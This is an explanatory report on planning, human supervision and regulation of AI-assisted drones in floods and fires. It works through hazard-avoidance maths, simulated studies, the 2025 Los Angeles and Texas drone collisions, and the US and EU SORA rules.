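Suppose 20 metres of a 100-metre direct route cross smoke with *H* = 0.5. The route's weighted length is 80 + 3 × 20 = 140 metres, so the planner would take a 130-metre route around the smoke but not a 150-metre one. Raising α to 20 makes the planner accept a route around the smoke of up to 300 metres, but no finite value rules out the smoke completely, so a penalty treats "Stay out of the smoke" as a preference rather than a prohibition.

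The hazard values also lack a natural unit. As written, Liu and Yan's formula sums over every measured point in a cell, so a cell with twice as many points gets twice the hazard at the same temperature. Someone would have to calibrate α for each sensor and setting.

### Capping the probability

A *chance constraint* limits the probability of harm, such as "at any moment, the chance of being inside the smoke must be at most 1%". Suppose the smoke has a straight edge in a known place, and the error in the drone's position towards that edge follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Only 1% of errors exceed 2.33 standard deviations towards the smoke, so the planner must keep the drone at least 2.33 × 2 ≈ 4.7 metres from the edge. If the edge's position is also uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5 metres, the combined standard deviation is √(2² + 5²) ≈ 5.4 metres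 and the required clearance rises to about 12.5 metres.

The 1% estimate is accurate only if the error model is accurate. If the drone's position error actually has a standard deviation of 4 metres, a clearance of 4.7 metres leaves a 12% chance of being in the smoke. If the drone has also lost satellite positioning and drifted 8 metres towards the smoke, as in the earlier example, it is almost certainly inside, but the planner still calculates 1%.

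A cap can also leave the planner with no permitted route, whereas a penalty nearly always produces one. This helps if the software then reports the conflict to the team leader, as it should when no path can satisfy the formula translated from an instruction. But a simple cap treats brushing the edge of the plume and flying through the middle as equally bad. A sensible planner would use a cap to keep the drone out of places it must not enter and a penalty to choose among the remaining routes.

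### How risk adds up

A 1% limit on risk at each moment can allow a much higher risk over the whole flight. If each minute of the sixteen-minute search carries an independent 1% risk, the total is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. If the risk in every minute comes from one shared cause, such as a single error in the smoke map, the total could be as low as 1%. Planners rarely have the data to tell which case is closer to the truth.

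The cautious solution is to divide the allowed risk among the position checks. If the software checks the drone's position once a second for sixteen minutes, it makes 960 checks. Allowing each check a risk of about 0.001% keeps the total below 1%, however the errors are related. With the 2-metre position error, this raises the required clearance from 4.7 metres to about 8.5.

Heat damage depends on how hot the surroundings are and how long the drone stays there. A drone crosses 20 metres of hot smoke in 4 seconds at 5 metres per second, but takes 10 seconds at 2 metres per second. VULCAN's route planner gives both crossings the same score because it measures only distance. A planner that slows the drone in poor visibility, which is otherwise sensible, could therefore expose it to more heat without changing the route's score.

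### Tests in simulated disasters

Liu and Yan have not yet published a test of the complete VULCAN system. They ran four existing planners on 200 search tasks in scanned buildings, with and without simulated fire. None of the planners took fire into account. The robots searched for objects such as chairs and beds, which stood in for people.

Fire reduced success by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points, although the researchers describe the drop in performance as substantial. Exposure to the fire is more informative. A planner that used a vision-language model to assign areas had a total exposure score of 4.9, compared with 7.2 to 11.2 for the others. It also needed the fewest steps, so part of its advantage came from finishing sooner. In one scene, smoke lowered a detector's confidence score for a chair from 0.87 to 0.15. In another, the detector falsely reported a toilet in a smoke-filled corridor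 with a confidence of 0.71.

#### When the hazard reports are wrong

Early reports in a disaster often put a hazard in the wrong place or miss it. Choi, Stagg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Exploration-Aware UAV Route Optimization and Path Planning*, treat each report as a region to inspect. Their software plans a route through all the reported regions, can add waypoints in neglected areas, and divides the spare flight distance among the legs of the route. It updates its hazard map as the drone takes measurements. If the map has changed enough and there is still distance to spare, the software looks for a new path and switches to it only if it is expected to yield more information.

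The simulated tests covered an area of one square kilometre with six to ten hazards. One to four of the hazards were missing from the reports, and the reported positions of the rest were typically off by about 100 metres in each direction. Over 48 set-ups with 100 trials each, replanning in flight reduced the mismatch between the drone's map and the true one by 15.9% more than following the best pre-flight plan, and by 36.3% more than sweeping back and forth. In a typical set-up, the software considered 46 new paths per mission and adopted 18. Each calculation took about a second on a laptop.

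The planner is designed to map hazards, so it steers towards them. A measurement updates the map only within 20 metres of the drone, and the plan does not limit how much smoke or heat the drone flies through. A team that wants to map smoke while keeping the drone out of it would need a longer-range sensor and a separate hard boundary. The simulated hazards stayed still, so the results provide little evidence of how the planner would handle drifting smoke.

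#### Finding a fire and following it

Webb and colleagues trained a drone to find a wildfire and keep it in view. A vision-language model compares the camera images with the phrase "an aerial image of an active wildfire with smoke plumes", and the drone receives a reward during training when the match improves. It can also receive a small extra reward for moving towards the part of the view that looks most like fire.

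When the fire was about 100 metres away and out of view, the drone found it in 171 seconds on average, compared with 641 seconds for a version without the vision-language model. From a kilometre away, only the version with the model found the fire, and it took almost 45 minutes on average, longer than many small drones can fly. Each result is based on five runs.

The full version also kept a nearby fire in view more than 96% of the time in a 5-metre-per-second wind and in low light. Flames stand out in the dark, so the low-light result is not evidence that the drone could detect a tree or a person.

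The training reward penalises collisions, wasted energy and flying above 400 metres, but has no term for heat or smoke. A drone trained this way could learn to hover directly over the flames, where the view is best.

#### Is the risk map worth following?

*WFDroneBench* (Puech, de Moor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether patrolling drones find new fires sooner by concentrating on high-risk areas or by covering the ground evenly. It simulated two drones, two charging stations and eight ground sensors on 474 fires, and counted a fire as found if a device detected it within 12 hours.

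With a US government map of annual burn probability, the risk-led patrol found 73% of large, fast-spreading fires, while even coverage found them all. With a mock "ground truth" map, which the researchers made by averaging the simulated fires in each area, the risk-led patrol found 100% and even coverage found 82%.

The percentages are consistent with a group of only 11 fires, so each gap amounts to two or three fires. Over all 474 fires, the two patrols' results were within one percentage point of each other with either map. The reversal is still plausible, because a patrol that concentrates on the wrong places leaves others unwatched, but it needs a larger test. The simulation gave the drones reliable risk updates and did not include the effects of wind and heat on them.

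Of the five projects, only WFDroneBench gave the planner a hazard map derived from the test fires, a map no real drone can have. The others used true positions in ways that affect their results less directly.

| Study | What guided the drone or robot | How the researchers used the true hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Ai and colleagues | depth images and its own motion | to train the network |
| Liu and Yan | camera-based maps, with no hazard map | to simulate the fire and score exposure |
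| Choi and colleagues | unreliable reports and noisy measurements | to generate measurements and score the final map |
| Webb and colleagues | camera images and its simulated position and speed | to simulate the fire |
| Puech and colleagues | annual burn map, or the averaged simulated fires | as the planner's map in half of the tests |

### Hazards that are on no map

A planner cannot avoid a hazard that is missing from its map and invisible to its sensors. Wires are the most familiar example. A flood can leave uncharted cables hanging from a broken bridge. A camera with 850 pixels across an 87-degree view sees about 4.5 centimetres per pixel at a distance of 20 metres, so a 1-centimetre cable fills less than a quarter of a pixel. Ai and colleagues note that the coarse range map in their system loses details such as thin branches, so the network also receives the full depth images.

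*Rotor wash* is the air that a helicopter pushes down to stay up. By a standard estimate, a hovering 8-tonne helicopter with a rotor 16 metres across pushes air through the rotor at about 13 metres per second, and the air can reach about twice that speed below. Few small drones could hold their position in a downdraught of 25 metres per second. A drone therefore has to avoid the air under a helicopter as well as the helicopter itself, but a camera cannot detect moving air.

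Fire also disturbs the air, and Webb and colleagues list updraughts and turbulence among the main difficulties of flying near wildfires. Heat reduces lift too. Air at 60°C is about 12% less dense than air at 20°C, so a propeller turning at the same speed produces about 12% less thrust. A thermal camera measures surface temperatures, so it can miss a column of hot, clear air when the fire below is out of view.

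### Collisions with crewed aircraft

Two collisions in 2025 show how a drone can interfere with rescue work. On January 9, during the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, a drone hit a Super Scooper, a water-scooping firefighting plane with two crew on board. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Culver City Man Agrees to Plead Guilty to Recklessly Crashing Drone* (2025), a private individual had launched the drone from the top of a car park to look at the damage. He flew it at least 2.5 kilometres and lost sight of it, although temporary flight restrictions banned drones near the fires.

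The drone made a hole of about 8 by 15 centimetres in the left wing. The plane landed safely, but repairs cost at least $65,169. The collision delayed aerial firefighting by 20 to 30 minutes, according to ABC7's *FBI working to piece together drone that damaged super scooper* (2025). The U.S. Forest Service warns that a drone can also disable an engine, damage the tail so that the plane becomes uncontrollable, or come through the windscreen and kill a pilot.

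The Texas collision occurred near Ingram on July 7, during the response to the Guadalupe River floods, between a National Guard Black Hawk helicopter and a small drone. The drone belonged to the Texas Department of Public Safety and was there to map the flood. The collision destroyed it and substantially damaged the helicopter's tail rotor blades, but the helicopter landed and nobody was hurt. The city of Kerrville first blamed a private drone flying illegally, as FOX 4's *Helicopter emergency lands in Kerrville after being hit by private drone* (2025) reported.

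Accounts differ on how the drone was flying. The fullest is from the US accident investigator, the NTSB, whose text is reproduced in Adam Report's *Sikorsky UH-60 Black Hawk incident occurred on July 7, 2025* (2025). In it, the drone team say they were flying by hand to the start of a programmed grid. AVweb's *Drone Strikes Texas-Flood Rescue Helicopter* instead describes an automated mapping flight in which the drone was returning home, and DroneXL (2025) reports a malfunction, which the NTSB text does not mention. The NTSB text deserves more weight because it gives the drone pilot's own statement, though the pilot has an interest in how the incident is explained.

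One pilot on the team flew the drone while another watched the sky and monitored the radio. If they heard an aircraft nearby, they would lower the drone to 50 feet (15 metres) and wait. Drones were to stay at or below 200 feet and crewed aircraft at or above 400, unless a crew had a specific need to go lower. The team received this rule only by word of mouth. They did not see the helicopter or hear its crew announce its position. The NTSB text does not give the height of the collision, so it is unclear which aircraft had left its altitude band.

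A person was flying the drone in Los Angeles, and probably in Texas too, so neither collision is evidence that autonomous avoidance failed or that it would have done better. A programmed grid with no information about the helicopter could have led to the same collision, and so could a language model following a clear instruction.

A drone cannot rely on a helicopter's crew to avoid a collision. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a 2023 collision in Florida describes a helicopter pilot who saw a drone in front of the windscreen, tried to avoid it and still hit it.

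The drone's own camera would not help much against a helicopter. Ai and colleagues gave every system in their simulations a sensing range of 20 metres, which a helicopter flying at 50 metres per second covers in 0.4 seconds. A drone sinking at 3 metres per second needs 15 seconds to follow the Texas team's rule and descend from 60 metres to 15, and the helicopter travels 750 metres in that time. The closest-approach formula works at that distance, but the drone would need the helicopter's position and speed from a radio broadcast, or a warning from someone listening to the right frequency.

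## What can a human supervisor catch?

A supervisor with a radio can hear a helicopter crew announce a low pass that the drone's software has no data on. The supervisor can also spot a plan that makes no sense, such as a search of the wrong riverbank. But to correct an error, the supervisor has to notice it in time and have a working link to the drone.

### What people add

*Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions* (Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer, 2020) describes a river rescue in which a drone finds someone in the water and can either call a second drone to bring a flotation device or keep the person in view until a boat arrives. Software can compare the two arrival times, but a human watching the video can see whether the victim is unconscious, already safe on a rock, or under branches that would block the delivery.

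Supervisors can also change which actions a drone may take without approval. For example, they might stop it from following possible victims on its own in weather that its vision software was not trained for.

### How much one person can watch

*UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026) cites long-standing research on how many robots one person can supervise. A common estimate is the time a robot can safely go without attention divided by the time each check takes, plus one. If a drone can fly alone for 90 seconds and each check takes 30, one person can manage four drones. If smoke cuts the safe time to 30 seconds, the limit drops to two.

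A supervisor who checks four drones in turn, for 30 seconds each, could miss a problem on one of them for 90 seconds. A drone flying at 8 metres per second covers 720 metres in that time, so fixed flight limits and backup controllers have to prevent collisions. But a drone that searches the wrong bank for 90 seconds loses only the time it needs to search about a tenth of its 14 hectares. Supervisors are better suited to catching errors like this, which build up over minutes.

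In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional pilots supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones through a mixed-reality headset. They kept track of the mission with five to ten drones, but with more than ten they mostly reacted to alerts. The drones inspected buildings along preplanned routes, so the limit would probably be lower in a flood.

Drawing attention to one drone can distract a supervisor from the others. An early version of the headset display automatically zoomed in on the selected drone, and pilots said this made them lose track of the wider mission. *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems* (Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas et al., 2026) warns that strong alerts can have the same effect.

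### CAIRN's rule for when to ask

CAIRN, the search system that Cleland-Huang and colleagues developed, uses probabilities to decide when to involve a human. It considers five search strategies: the region around the last known position, trails, waterways, shelters and contours. Their starting probabilities depend on the missing person, the terrain and the weather. For instance, a young child usually stays close by, while a healthy adult is more likely to follow a trail.

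The rule depends on how evenly the probability is spread among the strategies:

| | One strategy dominates | Several are about equal |
|---|---|---|
| Example | region 65%, waterways 12%, trail 10%, shelter 8%, contour 5% | region 23%, waterways 22%, trail 22%, shelter 21%, contour 12% |
| Drone may act alone | within the region search, or to switch to it | – |
| Drone may act but must notify | – | when it switches among the top four |
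| Drone must ask | before it switches to any other strategy | before it switches to contour |

CAIRN measures the spread using *entropy*, −Σ*p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each strategy. Dividing by the logarithm of the number of strategies gives a scale from 0 (certain) to 1 (all equally likely). The two examples score 0.69 and 0.99, so the cut-off has to lie between them.

#### The red hat

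In one simulated mission, seven drones search for a small girl last seen an hour earlier near a lake in the Rocky Mountains. The region search dominates at first. Then a drone finds a red hat:

1. Vision software labels the object a hat with high confidence, and a vision-language model describes it as a red hat floating in the lake.
2. A language model compares it with the girl's description and rates its relevance "high".
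3. The model concludes that the search should move to the lake and its shore, again with high confidence. It draws on a library of 73 pieces of search advice.
4. It chooses the waterways strategy and ranks the shore ahead of the lake.
5. Further prompts look for safety, legal and ethical objections, and determine whether a person needs to decide.
6. Unless a person rejects the clue, the software updates the probabilities and assigns the drones.

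For the update, the software counts "high" as 0.8, "medium" as 0.4 and "low" as 0.1. The strength of the clue is half its relevance score plus a quarter of each of the two confidence scores, which gives 0.8 for the hat. The software multiplies the probability of the waterways strategy by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8, then rescales all five probabilities to add up to 100%.

With the starting figures in the table's first example, waterways would rise from 12% to about 20%, and region would fall from 65% to 59%. The drone would still have to ask before switching. It also had to ask in the simulated mission, where a person confirmed the switch and a drone then found the girl on the shore.

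The waterways strategy would need three clues this strong to overtake the region strategy. A standard Bayesian update would multiply a strategy's odds by how much more likely the clue is if that strategy is right than if it is wrong, and a missing child's hat in a lake might justify a factor far above 1.8. The small factor limits the damage from a misjudged clue, but it means the supervisor has to recognise an urgent one.

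The rule also gives drones more freedom when the system is less certain. This makes sense if several strategies are equally good, because switching between them makes little difference. But if they only look equal because the system has poor information, a person's knowledge may be most useful at that point.

#### How far the tests went

Each language-model stage took 30 to 45 seconds with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. At that speed, the five reasoning stages would take two and a half to nearly four minutes, a long time if a child may be in the water. The language model also runs on a ground computer, so a drone that loses its radio link cannot have clues assessed or request permission.

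Cleland-Huang and colleagues tested CAIRN in a simplified simulation that left out takeoff and collision avoidance. They placed the relevant clues along plausible routes and set many of the probabilities and update factors by hand. They report that the system behaved as expected, but give no success rate over many missions. They planned to have it on real drones by autumn 2025. As of December 2026, no field results are publicly known, and the team's follow-up paper from April 2026 still describes real flights as future work.

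*Cognition Envelopes for Bounded Decision Making in Autonomous UAS Operations* describes an independent check on the language model's plans. The check is separate software that maps where the missing person could have walked and which features, such as trails, might have attracted them. It compares each area the model proposes to search with the most likely areas on the map, then accepts the plan, alerts a human supervisor or rejects the plan.

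The researchers ran the system on written search scenarios with pictures of clues. It correctly judged the relevance of 57 of 60 clues and missed three relevant ones, partly because it did not treat campfire smoke as significant. When clues lay within the expected search area, the check accepted 53% of plans, sent 43% to a person and rejected 5%. When clues lay far away, it accepted 26%, sent 30% to a person and rejected 44%.

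Plans passed the check more often when the software first added the clue to its map. This reduces interruptions but makes the check less independent, because the map changes only if the language model rates the clue as relevant. If the model wrongly rates a clue as relevant, that error can help the plan based on it pass.

Unlike CAIRN, the follow-up is meant to involve people more as uncertainty rises. Its formula sends a person some plans that it would otherwise reject. But it also makes automatic acceptance easier, so the total number of reviews could go up or down. The follow-up is also clearly faster. Its language-model stages took an average of 12 seconds per clue, and the check took another 3 seconds for an area of about 1 square kilometre and a minute for 66 square kilometres.

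### A convincing wrong answer

CAIRN's rule measures disagreement among strategies, so it can miss a language model's mistake about a clue. Cleland-Huang and colleagues give the example of a missing cyclist on a red bike. They showed a model a picture of a damaged blue and black bicycle and asked twice whether it was relevant. The model answered yes once, because the damage suggested an accident "despite differences" from the description, and no once, because the colour and tyres did not match.

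Both answers came with a reason, and a supervisor who saw only the first might well accept it. If the trail search already dominated, a drone could act on the wrong answer without asking anyone.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, tested how people respond to drones' mistakes. They showed recordings of simulated missions, each about 90 seconds long, to 78 online workers and seven people with drone experience. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and started tracking it. Five of the seven people with drone experience believed a person was there, although the drone's video was on the screen.

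In two other recordings, two drones reported events at the same time. When the notices were short, 64% of the workers understood both events, compared with 48% when the notices were detailed. Only about 20% said they had looked at both drones' video. The workers were divided among five recordings, so the gap between short and detailed notices could be due to chance.

The researchers conclude that explanations made people trust the drones too much. But every recording included an explanation, so the study cannot show that people would have done better without one. Their advice to keep notices short and make the evidence easy to check still seems sound. In the bicycle case, the display could show the picture beside the cyclist's description and hide the model's verdict until the supervisor has given their own.

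High trust in an AI assistant can be a warning sign. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (Saha, Rajanasiriyur Jagadeesha and colleagues, 2026), seven people monitored a simulated drone for about five minutes, with and without an AI assistant. They reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the assistant, and rated their trust in it highly. But the questionnaire measured how reliable the assistant felt, not whether participants had caught its mistakes.

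### Reviewing a plan before the flight

The strongest evidence for human review comes from *An LLM-based Framework for Human-Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025). Ten operators, from novices to experts, each tried four methods in ten simulated disaster scenes, for a total of 400 trials. In each scene, one drone mapped obstacles, a second searched for survivors with an infrared camera and a third relayed the radio signal. A collision, a lost link or flight into a zone of strong wind counted as failure.

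| Method | Missions completed | Average time | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator writes the program | 87% | 1,295 s | 71.2 |
| Basic language model | 11% | 393 s | 68.5 |
| Full system without human review | 62% | 387 s | 42.8 |
| Full system with human review | 94% | 463 s | 28.3 |

In the full system, the language model had extra information about search tactics and the drones. When review was required, the model showed the operator a summary of its plan, its reasoning and the program it had written, then waited for approval. Review raised the success rate from 62% to 94% and added 76 seconds on average.

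Part of the gain from review may have come from information the software lacked. Half the failures without review happened when a wind zone appeared during the flight. With review, an operator who received a weather alert could tell the system to avoid that area. Supplying such information is a good reason to have a supervisor, but it is different from finding a mistake in the plan.

The comparison with manual work is less useful, because the operators had to write and debug Python code. Rescue teams don't normally fly drones that way, and a map-based planning tool would have been a fairer test. The paper also reports that workload fell by 42.9%, but the drop was 42.9 points, or about 60%. It states that human review increased workload, but its results table shows the opposite, so it is unclear how tiring the reviews were.

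### When the supervisor causes the accident

In spring 2023, an autonomous drone crossed its geofence during a test and climbed to 734 feet (224 metres), above the legal limit of 400 feet. In *HIFuzz*, Chambers, Vierhauser and colleagues (2024) report that the supervising pilot had not set what the drone should do at the fence and had left the throttle too high. The pilot then lost track of the drone and reacted too late. The researchers consider it short-sighted to blame the operator for accidents like this, because a good design should allow for ordinary mistakes.

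The throttle shows how a design can lead to pilot error. The autopilot would not start the motors unless the throttle stick was fully down. But the drone would drop if the pilot later took over with the stick down, so the pilot had to move the stick to the middle during takeoff. This was stressful when several drones took off at once, and pilots often left the stick slightly out of place. The researchers changed the takeoff routine so that the stick could start in the middle.

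To find other problems, the researchers deliberately gave the system wrong or badly timed inputs. A program acted as the pilot in 700 simulated tests. The researchers then repeated 29 of these tests in the simulator with a person using a real controller, and judged 19 of them problematic. They had favoured tests with abnormal results when choosing the 29, so this is not an accident rate.

In three of the 29 tests, the pilot pressed the switch that cuts the motors. In the first, the drone landed at once, as intended, but in the second it flew back to its launch point. In the third, the onboard software kept overriding the pilot and the drone crashed. A rescue team therefore cannot assume that a person can always take control in an emergency.

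The researchers do a hazard analysis before they repeat a test outdoors. They list how each human action could go wrong, what would happen and how serious it would be, then check that a safeguard covers each failure. When the paper was written, they had repeated one test outdoors, which confirmed that a fix worked.

### Approving every action or waiting for an alert

Merritt and colleagues favour operator approval. In their prototype, an operator previews and confirms every movement request before a drone carries it out, and the system keeps a summary of what it did. Such records help when several people share a fleet and it might be unclear who approved what.

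Waiting for approval before each strip slows the search. If the east bank has sixteen strips that take a minute each, and the drone hovers for 10 seconds before each one, the waits add 160 seconds, or a sixth, to the search time. With six such drones, approvals would take up nearly all of the supervisor's attention, and the supervisor would probably start approving out of habit.

Supervision by exception needs far less attention, but it only works if the software can detect its own uncertainty. The translation system described earlier did not flag most of its errors on unfamiliar instructions, and a camera that misses people in the dark raises no alert either.

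For the example search, it seems best for the supervisor to approve the whole plan on a map before takeoff, including the bank, the smoke boundary and the return time. Alerts during the flight should use separate measurements, such as light levels and battery charge, as well as the model's own confidence. The supervisor should also be able to test whether the drone would report a person. A volunteer could lie on a part of the bank that the team has already checked on foot. If the drone flies over without reporting anyone, a "clear" report from it is weak evidence that the bank is empty in those conditions.

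## What do aviation regulators require?

Aviation regulators require evidence about the pilot, the aircraft and the airspace, and more of it for riskier flights. The drone rules in force in the United States and Europe in December 2026 contain no requirements written specifically for language models. A rescue service that wanted to give a drone the example instruction would have to apply rules written for pilots, radio links and autopilots to the model.

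### The United States

The FAA's main rule for small drones, Part 107 (2016), requires a certified remote pilot and normally limits flights to 400 feet (122 metres) above the ground. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a pilot or a network of observers must also keep the drone in sight throughout the flight, unless the FAA grants a waiver. This is a serious limit when a disaster area stretches for dozens of miles. It already affects the example search, because a half-metre drone at the bridge, 1.2 km away, looks as small as a half-millimetre speck at 1.2 metres.

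In an emergency, responders can request fast approval through the FAA's Special Governmental Interest process. They must already hold a Part 107 certificate or an FAA authorisation for their agency, which the FAA then amends for the operation. The approval lets them fly in a given area for a set time, but it does not require testing how the drone's software interprets instructions.

The FAA's proposed Part 108 rule, published in August 2025, would make drone flights beyond visual line of sight routine. The FAA missed the February 1, 2026 deadline that an executive order had set for the final rule (DroneXL, 2026), and a separate deadline set by law falls on December 7. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the White House had been reviewing the final rule since July 10 and that the FAA had not issued it by December 3. The text was not public when the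 review began (Harrison, 2026, *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review*), so only the proposal shows what the rule might contain.

The proposed rule for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) covers public safety flights but would not suit every rescue. Flights would have to start from pre-designated, access-controlled sites, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. A team that chooses a levee as its launch site an hour after a flood might therefore still need an emergency approval.

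The most disputed provision would make some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position give way to drones. Ryan lists exceptions for aircraft using airports and heliports, for busier controlled airspace and for the most densely populated areas. A flooded riverbank may fall under none of these exceptions, in which case a helicopter crew whose transmitter had failed would have to avoid a drone that they probably could not see. The FAA reopened public comment on this provision in January 2026, and Congress's audit office later found gaps in the agency's planning for collision avoidance.

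### Europe

According to the European Commission, the EU divides drone flights into open, specific and certified categories. The example flight belongs in the specific category because the drone flies out of the pilot's sight. The operator must assess the risk and get authorisation from the national aviation authority.

Operators usually assess the risk of a drone operation with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment, or SORA. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, adopted version 2.5 in September 2025. Operators must assess the risk, but EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) calls SORA an acceptable means of compliance, so they may propose another method. Some older approvals remain valid. Norway accepted applications under version 2.0 until March 31, 2026 and grants authorisations for two years, according to Civil Aviation Authority Norway's *Overgang til SORA 2.5*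 (2025).

Many rescue flights fall outside this system. Article 2 of the EU's basic aviation regulation, (EU) 2018/1139, excludes aircraft doing search and rescue, firefighting or police work for a public authority, although a country can choose to apply the EU rules to them. A state fire brigade may therefore follow national rules and not need SORA, while a company mapping flood damage for an insurer probably needs it.

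The United Kingdom has its own version of SORA. Its aviation authority's revised guidance took effect on October 1, 2026, according to sUAS News' *Navigating UK SORA* (2026).

### SORA step by step

SORA's targets are fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours and, in mostly uncontrolled airspace, fewer than one collision with a crewed aircraft per ten million. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) sets out ten steps:

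1. **Describe the flight.** The operator marks out the planned flight area, a margin around it for correcting problems, and a buffer on the ground where a failing drone could fall. A simple rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone is high.
2. **Find the ground risk class.** A table gives a number from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size, its top speed and the highest population density beneath it.
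3. **Reduce the ground risk.** The operator can subtract points if, for example, most people are indoors or the drone has a parachute.
4. **Find the air risk class.** This runs from a, where crewed aircraft are very rare, to d, where they are common.
5. **Reduce the air risk.** The operator might fly at a quieter time or in reserved airspace.
6. **Plan how to avoid other aircraft.** The higher the remaining air risk, the better the drone's system for detecting and avoiding traffic has to be.
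7. **Combine the two risks.** The result is the specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI.
8. **Keep the drone in its area.** The operator considers how many people live nearby, usually within at least 5 km, and how reliably the drone must stay away from them.
9. **Meet the safety objectives.** There are 17, covering matters such as maintenance, training, the radio link and human error.
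10. **Submit the evidence.** The operator assembles the documents that support the safety argument.

Each objective has a required robustness of low, medium or high. Robustness depends on how well a measure reduces the risk and how good the evidence for it is, and the weaker of the two sets the level. An excellent safeguard supported only by a declaration therefore counts as low. Medium robustness generally requires supporting evidence, and high robustness requires the authority or a body it appoints to verify the claim.

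### The example flight under SORA

The table covers a hypothetical drone that is less than a metre across, has a top speed of 25 metres per second, and flies over a suburb with 4,000 people per square kilometre. The assumed air risk class is b when there is little air traffic, and higher if the authority decides that rescue helicopters have made the airspace busier.

| Situation | Ground risk | Air risk | SAIL | Main evidence for the drone's design |
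|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents present, little air traffic | 5 | b | IV | EASA design verification report |
| Same, with credit for people being indoors | 4 | b | III | designer's declarations |
| 99% evacuated, little air traffic | 3 | b | II | designer's declarations |
| 99% evacuated, some helicopters | 3 | c | IV | EASA design verification report |
| 99% evacuated, many helicopters | 3 | d | VI | type certificate, as for crewed aircraft |

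At SAIL II, the operator must show that the flight meets 11 of the 17 objectives, ten of them at low robustness. At SAIL IV, all 17 apply and four need high robustness. At SAIL VI, all 17 need high robustness.

The credit for people being indoors is doubtful in a flood, when residents may be standing on roofs and levees. Flying slowly does not lower the ground risk class, because the ground risk table uses the drone's maximum speed. A drone capable of 30 metres per second would start in ground risk class 6, which means SAIL V, even if it never exceeded 10 metres per second on this flight.

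Evacuation lowers the ground risk by about one point for every 90% cut in the number of people exposed. The lowest class, 1, requires a *controlled ground area*, where everyone present knows about the flight and has accepted its risks. An area that the drone is searching for survivors cannot strictly qualify, because missing people, unlike briefed rescue workers, do not meet this condition. This makes little difference in this example, since one survivor in a map square of 200 by 200 metres amounts to 25 people per square kilometre, which gives class 3 and still SAIL II.

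Helicopters matter more, because in the table their arrival raises a flight over an evacuated area from SAIL II to IV or VI. No rescue team could get a type certificate during a flood. If the air risk is c, observers along the levee can lower it to b, as long as the pilot or an observer can always see the drone. EASA assumes that an observer can spot aircraft up to about 3.7 km away and requires a warning to reach the pilot within 15 seconds. A helicopter flying at 50 metres per second covers 3.7 km in 74 seconds, so the pilot would have nearly a minute to bring the drone down, but much less in smoke. The other solution is to reserve airspace for the drone and keep helicopters out.

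Losing satellite positioning can also raise the ground risk. The flight area has to allow for navigation error, so if the drone could drift 72 metres, as in the earlier example, the operator must widen the area by at least that much. The wider area may include occupied houses on the west bank, and its most densely populated part sets the ground risk class for the whole area.

### Where a language model fits

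EASA defines an *automatic system* as one that carries out predefined processes, and an *autonomous* drone as one that flies without the pilot being able to intervene. A supervised drone whose language model writes a new plan for each instruction fits neither definition. SORA has no glossary entry for AI or machine learning, but several of its 17 objectives still apply to such a drone.

The system safety objective covers new and complex features, which would probably include a language interface. At SAIL II, the designer only has to state compliance and give a simple written justification, including diagrams and a description of how the system works. This is weak evidence of safety for a model that may misinterpret an instruction.

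The objective on outside services covers any service whose loss would directly cause a loss of control. EASA's examples include communications and satellite positioning. A language model in the cloud could also qualify unless the drone can hover or fly home without it, which is a good reason to build in that ability. From SAIL III, the operator needs evidence that the service will work well enough for the whole flight. No operator could show that for satellite positioning under a bridge deck, so the drone would have to stay out or navigate another way.

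The objective for the control interface requires that the interface not confuse the crew or contribute to their errors. At SAIL II and III, the designer can evaluate this by inspection or analysis, without a demonstration. A designer inspecting the interface might notice a badly placed button but would probably not discover that the drone obeys one wording of a command and fails with another, as Zhou and colleagues' system often did.

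Flight hours can replace some of the other evidence, and EASA gives 3,000 hours for SAIL III. If the drone completes them without a loss of control, the operator can be 95% confident that the true loss-of-control rate is below one per 1,000 hours. Reaching 3,000 hours would take 9,000 twenty-minute flights. If the supplier updated the language model halfway through, the authority would have to decide whether the earlier hours still counted.

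A misread instruction does not fit SORA's categories well. If the team leader speaks clearly and the model chooses the wrong bridge, no person has made an error. The mistake may not be a malfunction either, because EASA defines a malfunction as operation outside specified limits, and a drone can search the wrong bridge without exceeding those limits.

SORA also covers only deaths among people not involved in the flight. A drone that wrongly reports the east bank clear and then lands safely could still meet every target. EASA removed the detailed cybersecurity requirements from the international version of SORA because it considered them disproportionate, but it still recommends a vulnerability assessment, particularly above SAIL III.

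### Rules written for AI

EASA's non-binding 2024 guidance on machine learning covers systems that assist or work alongside people. Developers who follow it define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and measure the model's performance on separate data. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal proposal for trustworthy AI in aviation, NPA 2025-07.

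This approach suits a person detector, because its developer can specify the light, height and amount of smoke. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, because suppliers rarely disclose all the training data and people can phrase an instruction in countless ways. A small model trained on a known set of examples, like Ping and colleagues' translator, would be easier to assess.

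The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been writing a joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing and certifying aviation products that use machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025. The planned first edition covers models that learn from labelled examples and stay fixed after training, so it would not cover most general-purpose language models. The standard is voluntary, though regulators could accept it as a way to meet their requirements.

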